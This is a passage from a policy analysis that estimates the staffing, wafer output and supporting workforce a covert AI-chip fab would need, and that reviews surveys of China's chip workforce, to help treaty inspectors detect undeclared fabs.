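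One could estimate output from revenue by assuming a price per wafer. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $2,402 million. SMIC earned an average of $907 for each 8-inch-equivalent wafer. At that price, Hua Hong would have sold about 98,000 wafers a month in 12-inch equivalent, and its staffing ratio would be about 78. At half that price, it would have sold twice as many wafers and the ratio would be 39. Hua Hong probably charges less than SMIC because its processes are older, but revenue alone is not enough to determine whether it needs more or fewer people per wafer.

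The headcount and revenue figures also come from different dates. Hua Hong was planning to buy 97.5 per cent of Huali, a related Shanghai chipmaker, so it might not have had the same fabs in mid-2026, when it employed 7,700 people, as when it earned the 2025 revenue. An inspector would have to match every headcount to a list of the company's fabs on the same day.

According to its filing, Hua Hong ran both its 8-inch and its 12-inch fabs at more than 100 per cent of capacity on average in 2025. A fab's stated capacity is an estimate based on a normal mix of products and normal maintenance time, and a determined owner can exceed it. Inspectors who estimate a hidden fab's output from its staff numbers would have to allow for it also running above normal capacity.

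### What moves the ratio

The number of mask layers probably matters most. SMIC's ratio of 45 is an average over the whole company, and much of its technology is old. Where its filing names a process generation for a current research project, that generation is between 28 nanometres and 0.18 micrometres, far behind the processes used to make leading AI chips. If SMIC's average wafer has 35 layers and staff rise in proportion to layers, the ratio for a 60-layer processor would be 77. A state without extreme-ultraviolet lithography would need even more layers, because it has to print the finest patterns in several passes with several masks.

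For each layer, an 8-inch fab has to process 2.25 wafers for every one that a 12-inch fab of the same capacity processes, so it needs 2.25 times as many people if each employee handles the same number of wafers. A state with many old 8-inch fabs can therefore have a large workforce for its capacity without having any undeclared fabs. Inspectors need a separate staffing ratio for each wafer size, since a national average would shift whenever an old fab closed.

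Making many different products adds engineering work that wafer counts do not measure. SMIC takes each customer's design through a small trial batch and then "risk production", in which it improves the yield and expands capacity before full production begins. Its chips range from display drivers and image sensors to memory and smartphone parts, and each new design brings its own problems. A hidden fab with one design would go through these stages once, so it could manage with fewer engineers per wafer than a commercial foundry, at least after that design worked.

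A new fab has a high ratio for the first few years because it hires people before it has work for all of them. Suppose a fab will eventually employ 2,000 people and start 40,000 wafers a month, or 50 employees per 1,000 monthly wafers. If it already has 1,500 employees when it reaches its first 10,000 wafers a month, its ratio is 150. Fabs hire early partly to train people. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) cites a government survey in which companies reported that engineers new to the industry typically needed one to two years of additional training. A state could also use early hiring as cover, because a declared fab that was slow to reach full production would provide a good excuse for a long staff list for several years.

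Outsourced maintenance makes the staff-per-wafer ratio look too low. Machine makers often station their own engineers at a customer's fab to do work that the fab's equipment engineers would otherwise do, but the fab doesn't employ them. If a fab has 900 employees and 100 visiting engineers, the filing lists 900 people, although the work takes 1,000. A hidden fab could hardly invite a foreign supplier to send a repair team, so it would need its own people or engineers from a domestic machine maker that would keep the secret. Inspectors would also have to count each visiting engineer exactly once, either at the fab or under other known work.

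Research staff raise the ratio. SMIC had 2,403 at the end of 2025, and excluding them lowers its ratio from 45 to 39. Excluding sales and support staff as well lowers it to 36. A hidden fab that copied a process from a declared one could leave most of the research at the declared fab, but it would need some of the people who first made the process work, because a process usually needs adjustment in a new building. The ratio for operation and production staff is therefore a better starting point for a secret fab than the company total.

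Automation reduces the number of operators first, then some of the technicians' work, and affects engineers least. SMIC's accounts are consistent with this. The company spent $100 million on direct labour in 2025, 4.4 per cent less than the year before, while making 19.7 per cent more wafers. That is about $6,200 for each of its 16,113 operation and production staff, compared with average pay of $81,000 for research staff. Direct labour must therefore cover only some of the production workforce, presumably the people who handle wafers, with engineers' pay recorded under other manufacturing expenses. As a fab automates, its total staff can fall sharply while its engineers remain, so an old ratio of total staff to wafers goes out of date faster than one for engineers. Engineers therefore make up the largest share of staff in fabs with the fewest staff per wafer.

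### How many of them are engineers

SMIC does not list its engineers separately. Its 16,113 operation and production staff include everyone from wafer handlers to yield specialists, and the only indication of the mix is education data for the whole company. Of all SMIC's employees, 849 have doctorates, 7,117 have master's degrees and 7,155 have bachelor's degrees. The other 4,831 have a junior college education or less.

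The research department accounts for 1,836 of the 7,966 people with a postgraduate degree, which leaves 6,130 in the rest of the company. Even if all 1,436 people in sales and support had one, 4,694 would work in operation and production, or 29 per cent of the staff there. Few people with a postgraduate degree load wafers, so this is a reasonable minimum for the number of production engineers. It amounts to about 11 engineers per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity.

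The maximum is a much looser bound. At most 13,285 operation and production staff have a degree of any kind, or about 30 per 1,000 wafers. Some of them must be supervisors, planners or technicians, since a bachelor's degree is a common qualification for skilled work in Chinese factories. So the real number of engineers is probably nearer the middle of the range than the top. These figures describe SMIC's present mix of chips. Scaling them from 35 mask layers to 60 gives 18 to 51 engineers per 1,000 wafers.

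Karsten and Koslosky state that scientists and engineers make up 39 per cent of the fabrication workforce in the United States, but the source they cite does not support this figure. The source is a press release, reprinted in Semiconductor Digest, about the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023). In the release, 39 per cent is the share of technicians in a projected shortage of 67,000 workers by 2030. Engineering jobs account for 41 per cent of that shortage and computer science jobs for 20 per cent. These percentages describe jobs that companies may fail to fill, in chip design as well as manufacturing, rather than the current workforce in fabs. Karsten and Koslosky may have had other grounds for the number.

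The share of engineers and scientists can also be estimated by subtracting other staff from the total. Karsten and Koslosky put technicians and similar workers at nearly half of all foundry jobs. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that managers, office workers and other support staff make up 26 per cent of the wider US chip industry's workforce. If technicians are 48 per cent of a fab's staff and support staff are 26 per cent, engineers and scientists are the remaining 26 per cent. But the support figure includes design companies, which may have larger sales and administrative departments. At SMIC, sales and support staff are only 7 per cent of employees. Using that figure instead raises the share of engineers and scientists to 45 per cent.

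The 39 per cent lies between these results, so it may be about right even though the citation is wrong. A range of 25 to 45 per cent is safer than relying on that figure alone, and even the share of technicians behind it is uncertain. Karsten and Koslosky report that 82 per cent of jobs in the technician category require no more than a high school diploma, which would be about 40 per cent of foundry jobs. They also report that only about a third of fab jobs are open to people whose highest qualification is a high school diploma or a two-year college degree. The second share includes jobs for people with two-year degrees, so it should be at least as large as the first. The two estimates most likely conflict because they cover different sets of workplaces.

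Vacancy figures have the same problem. According to Karsten and Koslosky, 5 per cent of engineering positions at US companies were unfilled in 2022, and semiconductor manufacturing was short of about 7,000 engineers. If both numbers described the same workforce, it would have about 140,000 engineering posts. The Semiconductor Industry Association counts 206,000 jobs of every kind in US chip manufacturing, so engineers would fill two-thirds of them. That share seems too high for a fab, and the 5 per cent presumably includes engineers who design chips. Inspectors who combined national statistics without checking which workers each one covers could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

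US fabs kept running during the shortage with thousands of posts empty, so companies employ, or would like to employ, more engineers than they strictly need. A hidden fab could run with the same staffing gaps, with some loss of yield.

Job advertisements are not much help in estimating how many people a fab employs. Karsten and Koslosky found 3,441 advertisements for US chip manufacturing jobs between January 2023 and April 2025, and engineers were the largest category, ahead of technicians. But advertisements reflect hiring rather than staff numbers, so jobs with high turnover appear more often. A company may also fill dozens of technician posts from one notice or through a local college. TSMC, which was building fabs in Arizona at the time, placed few advertisements that met the study's criteria.

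Some engineers also have too little experience to count as specialists in the balance. Of SMIC's 2,403 research staff, 994 are under 30. Someone who finishes a master's degree at 25 has five years' experience at about 30, so with a five-year threshold about 40 per cent of the department would not count. If production engineers have similar ages, a fab with 25 engineers per 1,000 wafers has only about 15 specialists per 1,000 wafers. Inspectors who subtracted all 25 from a pool of experienced people would subtract too many and hide a real gap.

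### A working range

For a 12-inch fab making 60-layer processors, the assumed productivities give 40 to 133 employees per 1,000 wafers. SMIC's ratios, scaled from 35 layers to 60, range from 62 operation and production staff per 1,000 wafers of stated capacity to 91 total staff per 1,000 wafers made. A cautious range for total staff is therefore 40 to 130 per 1,000 wafers, though both ends are based on assumptions rather than measurements. A reasonable working figure is 75, near the middle of the SMIC estimates.

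Engineers are probably a larger share of staff in fabs with fewer employees per wafer, because those fabs have probably automated most of their manual work. In a fab with 40 employees per 1,000 wafers, a 45 per cent share gives 18 engineers. A fab with 130 probably has many operators and technicians, and a 25 per cent share gives about 33 engineers. Rounding outwards gives a range of 15 to 35 engineers per 1,000 wafers, with 25 as a working figure. Pairing the lowest total with the lowest share and the highest with the highest would widen the range to between 10 and nearly 60, but both combinations are unlikely.

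| Per 1,000 wafer starts a month, 60 mask layers | Low | Working figure | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All staff | 40 | 75 | 130 |
| Engineers | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Engineers, if share and total vary independently | 10 | 25 | 60 |

The scaled SMIC estimate of 18 to 51 engineers overlaps most of the narrower range but extends well above it, so the upper limit is less certain than the lower. The lower limit is based on an assumed productivity of 50 layers per employee per day, which a highly automated fab with a single product might exceed. For fabs much smaller than 10,000 wafers a month, the upper half of the range is probably the better guide, because any fab needs a minimum crew.

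To set a ceiling on hidden capacity, inspectors should use the low staffing figure, because the fewer engineers a state needs per wafer, the more wafers its hidden engineers can make. At 15 engineers per 1,000 wafers a month, 1,000 missing engineers could run about 67,000 wafers a month, compared with about 29,000 at 35 engineers.

The range for total staff is too wide to be much use for checking a declared fab. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month and actually employs 3,000 people has 75 staff per thousand monthly wafer starts. It could add 2,000 false names and still stay below 130. Comparing the fab with its own earlier capacity and staff would be a much tighter test, although SMIC's ratio shifted by 5 per cent in a year when compared this way. The same shift at this fab would be 150 people.

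## The smallest workforce for a hidden fab that matters

A staffing ratio lets inspectors estimate how many engineers a given wafer output requires, but they still have to decide how much hidden output matters. A laboratory that makes a few working processors a year is technically an undeclared fab, but nobody would abandon a treaty over it. AI chips have no natural threshold like the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, because a few more chips are always slightly more useful. Inspectors therefore have to set the threshold by comparing hidden output with the computing power that everyone else has.

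### How much hidden output would matter

Most of the plausible range for the smallest output that matters lies between 100,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents a year. The largest AI data centre in the world held about 100,000 in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. The size of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the nearly 1.2 million at the largest site, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

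ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from every source. More than a third of these are in other countries, where Chinese companies rent them remotely. Another 904,000 come from chips that Chinese firms designed, though foreign factories made some of the silicon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to make 23 million.

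| Comparison | H100-equivalents | 100,000 as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 123% |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 11% |
| Chips from Chinese designers so far | 904,000 | 11% |
| Largest AI data centre | 1.2 million | 9% |
| All computing power available to China | 2.8 million | 4% |
| World stock | 20 million | 0.5% |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | 0.4% |

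A hidden fab making 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would therefore add little to the world's total but a noticeable amount to China's. The chips' capability matters more than their share. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, one year's output from the smaller fab could reach 10²⁵ operations in three days and 10²⁷, the loosest limit, in about 290 days. A million H100-equivalents could reach the loosest limit in a month, though Huawei's less mature software would slow both down.

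Two recent estimates of hidden chips give these numbers some context, but both concern chips diverted after a known factory made them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines court cases and press reports about missing chips with evidence from the Chinese black market. A hidden fab making 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would need more than six years to produce what smugglers brought in over about two. A state has little reason to build a secret fab until an agreement has closed off smuggling and other easier routes.

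The other estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in 2026 published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly. The group estimated how many chips China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began a year before the deal and the United States enforced its own policies competently. Its 80 per cent range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the project. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the median would be around 0.75 per cent.

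Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the group expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on the rest of the world having far more chips, and on the secret programme not learning too much from everyone else's research.

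The right threshold therefore depends on how the agreement affects declared production. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If Nvidia's output grew at that rate for three years, 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 0.4 per cent of its yearly output to about 0.03 per cent. Under an agreement that allowed such growth, 1 million H100-equivalents a year would be a reasonable threshold. If the agreement froze or shrank the declared stock, a hidden fab's share would rise every year, and inspectors should worry about 100,000 a year.

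Either threshold also has to account for how long a fab could run undetected. Five years of production at the lower rate would yield 500,000 H100-equivalents, minus any that had failed. If inspectors expected to take five years to detect a fab, they would have to set the yearly threshold at a fifth of the total stock they were willing to leave undetected.

### From AI chips to wafers

The obvious process for a hidden Chinese fab is the 7-nanometre-class one that SMIC already uses for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) explains that "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of technology and no longer to any dimension on the chip. SMIC's version, which does not use extreme-ultraviolet lithography, entered volume production in 2023, five years after TSMC had an equivalent.

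Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing performance of an H100, so an output of 100,000 H100-equivalents means 200,000 finished chips. Epoch AI describes each chip as two main pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 400 square millimetres each, joined to memory in a single package. If 80 per cent of packages work, as Epoch assumes elsewhere, the fab must supply 500,000 good dies for 250,000 packages.

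A 12-inch wafer has room for about 143 dies of this size once the incomplete ones at the edge are left out. How many work depends on the density of defects, and SMIC keeps its yields secret. Epoch gives an example in which 70 per cent of phone chips work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. If defects land on the wafer at random, then

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

and a 70 per cent yield on 1.37 square centimetres implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and only 12 per cent of dies twice that size. A wafer would then give about 50 good Ascend dies, enough for roughly ten H100-equivalents after packaging losses. The fab would need 10,000 wafers a year, or about 830 a month.

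The 70 per cent in Epoch's example is an assumption, so the range has to be wide. The low case below halves the defect density and raises the packaging yield to 90 per cent. The high case doubles the defect density and lowers the packaging yield to 70 per cent, as might happen at a new site with few staff.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defects per cm² | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Share of dies that work | 59% | 35% | 12% |
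| Share of packages that work | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 19 | 10 | 3 |
| Wafers a month for 100,000 a year | 440 | 830 | 2,700 |
| Wafers a month for 1 million a year | 4,400 | 8,300 | 27,000 |

The number of wafers needed also depends on the chip's design. Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and, by ChinaTalk's totals, is equivalent to about 0.77 of an H100. Each chip is more powerful than a 950, but at the middle defect density only 18 per cent of its dies would work. The same yearly output would therefore take about 1,900 wafers a month, more than twice as many as with the 950. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason, and a hidden fab would presumably do the same. It could also use some faulty dies by switching off their broken parts, which would reduce the number of wafers needed.

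Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, provide a check, although one of their figures cannot be right as written. They say SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month from at most 20,000 wafers. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would give 1.6 million even if every die worked. The claim makes sense if "a month" should be "a year". They also say SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, which they forecast at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If that is a yearly total, at least 17 per cent of the dies made must work, which is close to the 18 per cent above.

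The 830 wafers of the middle case are only 1.4 per cent of that capacity. A state could take them from a declared fab and under-report the fab's output far more easily than it could build another fab. A hidden fab makes sense only if inspectors are already counting wafers and chips at the declared ones.

### Why a small fab needs more people per wafer

The working ratio of 75 employees per 1,000 wafers a month comes from large companies and fails at small scale, because much of the staffing a fab needs depends on how many kinds of machine it has, regardless of how many wafers it makes. For the middle-case fab, the ratio gives 62 employees, 21 of them engineers, which is too few to run any advanced fab.

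Lithography shows how little equipment the smaller output requires. Suppose a lithography machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs for 500 hours a month, allowing for maintenance and waiting, so it can make 75,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 75 exposures, because finer patterns take several passes, one machine can handle 1,000 wafers a month. The owner would want a second machine, since a breakdown would otherwise stop the fab. But the fab needs people who can repair these machines whether it starts 100 wafers a month or 1,000.

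The same is true of etching, deposition, implantation, polishing, cleaning and the other steps. A large fab might have 40 etching machines, and its specialists can divide them up and learn from comparing them. A small fab might have six, each doing a different job, so its team needs to know nearly as much even though it looks after fewer machines.

Staffing a fab at night and on weekends takes more people. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, illness and training raise this to about five. A fab could send everyone home at night, but some wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps, and the air, water and gas systems have to keep running.

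Some engineering work does not shrink with the size of the fab. Process integration engineers make the separate steps work as one sequence. If a change in etching damages a layer that a later polishing step depends on, they must find a compromise. A 7-nanometre process has as many of these conflicts at 500 wafers a month as at 50,000. Yield engineers at a small fab have just as many possible causes of defects to investigate but fewer wafers to learn from, so they may take longer to find each fault.

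### The minimum crew

Counting machines and posts gives a rough minimum workforce. The estimate below assumes 12 groups of production steps and 50 distinct kinds of machine, both round numbers for a process of this type. At least two equipment engineers must know each kind of machine, in case one is ill or leaves. In the middle case each engineer covers two kinds, so the fab needs 50 equipment engineers. It needs 25 in the low case, where each covers four kinds, and 100 in the high case, where each covers one.

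The middle case has four process engineers for each group of steps and two technicians on duty per group at all hours. The low case has three process engineers and one technician post per group, which four people cover by working longer hours. The high case has six process engineers and three technician posts per group. The numbers for integration, yield and general staff are judgement calls.

| Role | Low | Middle | High |
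|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equipment engineers | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Process engineers | 36 | 48 | 72 |
| Process integration engineers | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Yield and test engineers | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Engineers covering nights and weekends | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| **All engineers** | **100** | **178** | **312** |
| Technicians | 48 | 120 | 180 |
| Air, water, gas, power and safety | 24 | 50 | 80 |
| Operators, planning, computing, management, security | 40 | 80 | 150 |
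| **All staff** | **212** | **428** | **722** |

Real small fabs suggest that the low case is too low. SkyWater, an American foundry, had roughly 700 employees before it bought a second, larger fab in 2025. Most of them worked at a plant in Minnesota that makes 8-inch wafers with much older and simpler processes. But SkyWater also develops processes for many customers and sells its services, which a secret fab with one product would not do.

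Rapidus, a Japanese company that is trying to make 2-nanometre chips, had several hundred employees when it started its pilot line in 2025. It had also sent engineers to IBM in the United States to learn the process. Its process is harder than SMIC's, and part of its staff was preparing for mass production. However, a pilot line does not have to deliver a fixed number of working chips every month. Staffing at both companies suggests a workforce between the middle and high cases, unless a declared fab does much of the engineering and hands over a finished process.

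Governments have built small, secret fabs before. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had a company build a chip plant at its Maryland headquarters to supply the agency's own needs, according to *What's really inside a secret chips project* (2024), an article about a later plan to make military chips in a separate facility. A critic of the later plan warned that with such a one-off "you get stuck at whatever technology node that is". The NSA plant shows that a state can run a fab for a single secret customer, but it is weak evidence about AI chips, which have to be made in far larger numbers and with a much more demanding process.

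A simple way to estimate the workforce of a fab that makes more than 1,000 wafers a month is to start with the minimum crew and add staff for each additional 1,000 wafers a month. The usual ratios are 40, 75 and 130 people for all staff and 15, 25 and 35 for engineers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents a year: all staff | 210 | 430 | 940 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents a year: engineers | 100 | 180 | 370 |
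| 1 million H100-equivalents a year: all staff | 350 | 980 | 4,100 |
| 1 million H100-equivalents a year: engineers | 150 | 360 | 1,200 |

This method slightly overstates the staff of large fabs, because the usual ratio already includes some of the fixed crew. CSET's *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High Skilled Foreign Talent*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that logic fabs (which make processors rather than memory) generally need 3,000 workers. At 75 workers per 1,000 monthly wafer starts, a fab of that size would start 40,000 wafers a month. The method gives about 3,350 people for the same fab, which is about 12 per cent too high, but this error is small compared with the difference between the cases.

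In the middle case, ten times the output takes only about twice as many engineers, so counting engineers is a poor way to tell a fab that matters a little from one that matters a great deal. For the same reason, lowering the chip threshold below 100,000 hardly changes the task. A fab making 20,000 H100-equivalents a year would still need about 180 engineers, and fewer could not run one at all.

Not all of these engineers need long experience. If 60 per cent have five years or more, as the ages of SMIC's research staff suggest for that company, the middle-case fab would draw about 110 people from the specialist pool for the lower output and 220 for the higher. A state building a new fab without outside help would probably want a more experienced team. In the high case for the lower output, a fab staffed entirely by experienced engineers would need 370 specialists, still far fewer than the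 1,500 in the invented examples above.

### The people outside the fab

Dies must be packaged with memory before they can be used, and memory is the hardest part for China to supply. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. The 96-gigabyte version of the Ascend 950 takes four stacks. The 250,000 packages in the middle case would need a million stacks a year, half of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce in 2026. A state could hardly divert that many from a monitored supply unnoticed. But it might stockpile them before the agreement began, just as Chinese firms bought 13 million foreign stacks ahead of US export controls.

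Ordinary memory would be much easier to obtain. Another version of the Ascend 950 already uses no high-bandwidth memory and has 128 gigabytes of what is probably a slower type. If one wafer gives 1,500 gigabytes of working memory, 250,000 packages would use about 1,800 memory wafers a month, or 0.7 per cent of the 257,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for CXMT in 2026. But this version of the chip moves data more slowly, at 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, while Epoch thinks it suits the stage in which a model processes the user's input. A secret memory fab would avoid the problem but need a second minimum crew. CSET estimates that a full-sized memory fab needs 6,000 workers, twice as many as a logic fab.

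Packaging 250,000 chips a year means about 30 an hour, which a small production line could handle. Experienced staff would be easy to find because China has large packaging companies. Each package also needs an interposer, a base with dense wiring that connects the processor to its memory. The interposer is usually silicon too, but its features are coarse enough for an older declared fab to make.

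A fab with a single design needs only one set of masks and occasional replacements. A declared mask shop could make them, although its staff would see the patterns and might recognise the design as an AI chip. Materials are the easiest input to hide, because silicon, gases and chemicals for another 830 wafers a month would add only about 0.2 per cent to SMIC's orders.

Engineers who can maintain the machines are harder to borrow, and foreign machines also need replacement parts that only their makers produce. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of machines to use in its own fabs and to copy, and has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to build the copies. Engineers from such a toolmaker could visit a hidden fab while staying on the toolmaker's payroll. The figures below are rough guesses for an output of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year.

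| Work outside the fab | People needed | Could declared industry supply it? |
|---|---:|---|
| Packaging and final testing | 50–200 | Yes, if the dies can be moved unnoticed |
| Memory | 0, or several hundred for a secret fab | Ordinary memory easily, high-bandwidth memory with difficulty |
| Masks | 0–60 | Yes, but staff would see the design |
| Machine maintenance and parts | 20–100 | Partly, through domestic toolmakers |
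| Materials and purchasing | 10–40 | Yes |

Without a memory fab, the supporting workforce is 80 to 400 people. Few of them would appear in an engineer balance even if they worked on the project full time, because packaging and purchasing staff do not count as specialists in advanced fab work. Those who helped while employed at a declared company would not appear either. Inspectors would be more likely to find this part of the project by tracking memory and spare parts.

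### Whether such a fab is feasible today

Koopmanschap and Barten rule out covert frontier fabs today because of their size and complexity. Size is the weaker reason, because a fab starting 830 wafers a month might have around 100 large machines and 430 staff, which is modest for a factory. Their claim also covers only frontier chips. An Ascend 950 has half the performance of a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but it could still be good enough for a state to break an agreement with.

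Complexity is a better argument. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC still has poor yields on its 7-nanometre processes, even with its best engineers. A secret team would have to do as well with fewer people, fewer wafers to learn from and no open help from foreign suppliers. In the high case, the team gets only three H100-equivalents from each wafer, and if the defect density doubled again, it would get fewer than one.

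Weak chips would also make the project easier to find once the chips left the fab. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, one year's output of 100,000 would draw about 210 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts if nobody has hidden them, so staying below that size would take more than 20 sites for every year of production. More efficient chips would reduce the number of sites, but the owner would still have to house and power them.

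A supply of unregistered lithography machines would make a covert fab more practical. Patel and colleagues say that an older ASML model, which Chinese companies can still buy, can make 7-nanometre chips. A state that put three or four of these aside before an agreement would have enough for the smaller fab. A state that could build its own machines would not need to hoard them. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that a prototype in Shenzhen has a target of 2028 for producing working chips, and that 2030 is more realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chip-making machines as well as chips, which would help most if it began before stockpiles or domestic production had grown.

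The number of people who know the process is growing as well. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and forecast 80,000 in 2027. At 25 engineers per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, the workforce would grow from about 1,100 engineers to 2,000, not counting those at Huawei's own fabs. SMIC would have struggled to do without the 180 engineers in the middle case in 2025, when they would have been about one in six of the group, but by 2027 they would be one in eleven.

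## Surveys of China's chip workforce

A hidden fab might need only about 180 engineers, so inspectors would want to know fairly precisely how many a state has. For China, the usual starting point is a series of white papers on chip workers, which put the whole industry at 570,700 people at the end of 2021. That total includes chip designers, packaging workers and office staff. Estimating the number of experienced fab engineers from it takes several more steps, and the white papers are useful for only the first two.

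### Who publishes the figures

CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, produces the main series of workforce surveys with the China Semiconductor Industry Association and other partners. A new edition has come out every year or two. For the November 2022 edition, the compilers surveyed more than 2,000 chip companies and over 400 educational institutions, according to Cao's article *Tech war* in the South China Morning Post. How they scaled the replies up to a national total is unclear. They probably missed many small firms, since China has about 3,900 chip design companies, 87 per cent of them with fewer than 100 employees, according to National Business Daily's *中国半导体行业协会魏少军：八成以上集成电路设计企业为小微企业* (2026). Such omissions matter less for fabs, which are few and large.

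The consultancy JW Insights publishes its own reports about once a year. According to Yiran (依然) in *JW Insights' white paper points to a severe shortage of IC talents*, it worked on the 2021 edition for six months with three recruitment and job-market firms. Another consultancy, Beyond Consulting, published a report with the chip designer Arm China in 2023. Some cities have their own series. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host IC HR summit* (2026), everyone who attended an industry meeting that April would receive the latest Shanghai white paper. In Hefei, JW Insights counted 32,000 chip workers at 458 companies in 2023.

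The city reports are therefore fairly current, but the national total is out of date. Chinese journalists were still quoting old editions of the white paper in October 2026, and the newest national headcount in general circulation is from the end of 2021.

| End of year | All staff | Design | Manufacturing | Packaging and testing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | about 400,000 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 461,000 | 160,000 | 144,000 | 156,700 |
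| 2019 | 511,900 | 181,200 | 171,900 | 158,800 |
| 2021 | 570,700 | – | – | – |

The 2019 row comes from *集成电路人才缺口逐步缓解* (China Electronics News, 2020), and the 2018 row is calculated from the growth rates in that article. The manufacturing workforce grew fastest in 2019, by 19 per cent, while the packaging and testing workforce barely grew. The industry's total workforce grew by 11 per cent that year, then by an average of 5.6 per cent a year until the end of 2021.

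The 2019 figures for the three sectors add up exactly to the total, so companies that make chip machinery or materials have no category of their own. The compilers either left those companies out or divided them among the three sectors. This complicates an engineer balance, because toolmakers employ many people who could run a fab.

Company reports offer a rough check on the national total. Li Panpan's *JW Insights Report releases latest profile of professionals* gives 456,600 employees at 135 listed chip companies in 2021. If the national total includes all of them, only about 114,000 people remain for all unlisted companies combined, which seems too few given that these include large memory makers, foreign-owned fabs and thousands of small design firms. Some listed companies have staff abroad or in other businesses, which would explain part of the discrepancy. But the white paper's total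 may also be too low, which would make the ceiling on hidden capacity too low as well.

### Why the shortage figures disagree

Most coverage of these reports concerns how many workers China lacks, and the published answers range from 35,000 to 300,000.

| Report | Year it describes | Demand | Stated shortage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Peking University | 2019 | – | 300,000 |
| JW Insights, 2021 | 2020 | 720,000 | 200,000 |
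| White paper, 2019–2020 edition | 2022 | 744,500 | – |
| Beyond Consulting and Arm China | 2022 | 199,300 | 35,000 |
| JW Insights, 2023 | 2023 | 766,500 | 200,000 |
| White paper, 2022 edition | 2024 | 789,000 | 220,000 |

The shortage in the last row is apparently just three years of expected growth. CCID's consulting arm forecast a shortfall of 220,000 people for 2024, according to China Daily's *Semiconductor industry to overcome challenges*. That is close to the difference between the 789,000 people the industry would need by 2024 and the 570,700 it employed at the end of 2021, which is 218,300. The shortage would have been the same size even if companies had gone on to hire all of those people on schedule.

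The expected growth is itself sensitive to assumptions. Yiran reports that the 744,500 for 2022 came from the industry's growth trend and its output per head, which amounts to:

demand = expected sales ÷ sales per employee

China's chip sales in 2021 were 1,046 billion yuan, or about 1.83 million yuan for each of the 570,700 employees. If the 2022 edition used the same method and held sales per employee constant, it assumed sales growth of 11.4 per cent a year. If sales per employee instead rose by 5 per cent a year, the same total sales would need only 682,000 people in 2024, and the shortage would halve to 111,000.

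JW Insights' numbers are probably not independent support for the white paper. The forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 rise by 22,000 and then by 22,500, which is suspiciously regular for separate surveys by different organisations. Yiran also attributes the 2019–2020 white paper to JW Insights, although its years match CCID's edition. In *The latest JW Insights' Talent Report sheds light on a staggering demand*, Yuan reports a shortage of 200,000 for 2023, the same round number as for 2020. Subtracting that shortage from 2023 demand implies a workforce of 566,500, slightly smaller than the white paper's total for two years earlier. Averaging these reports would probably count one forecast several times.

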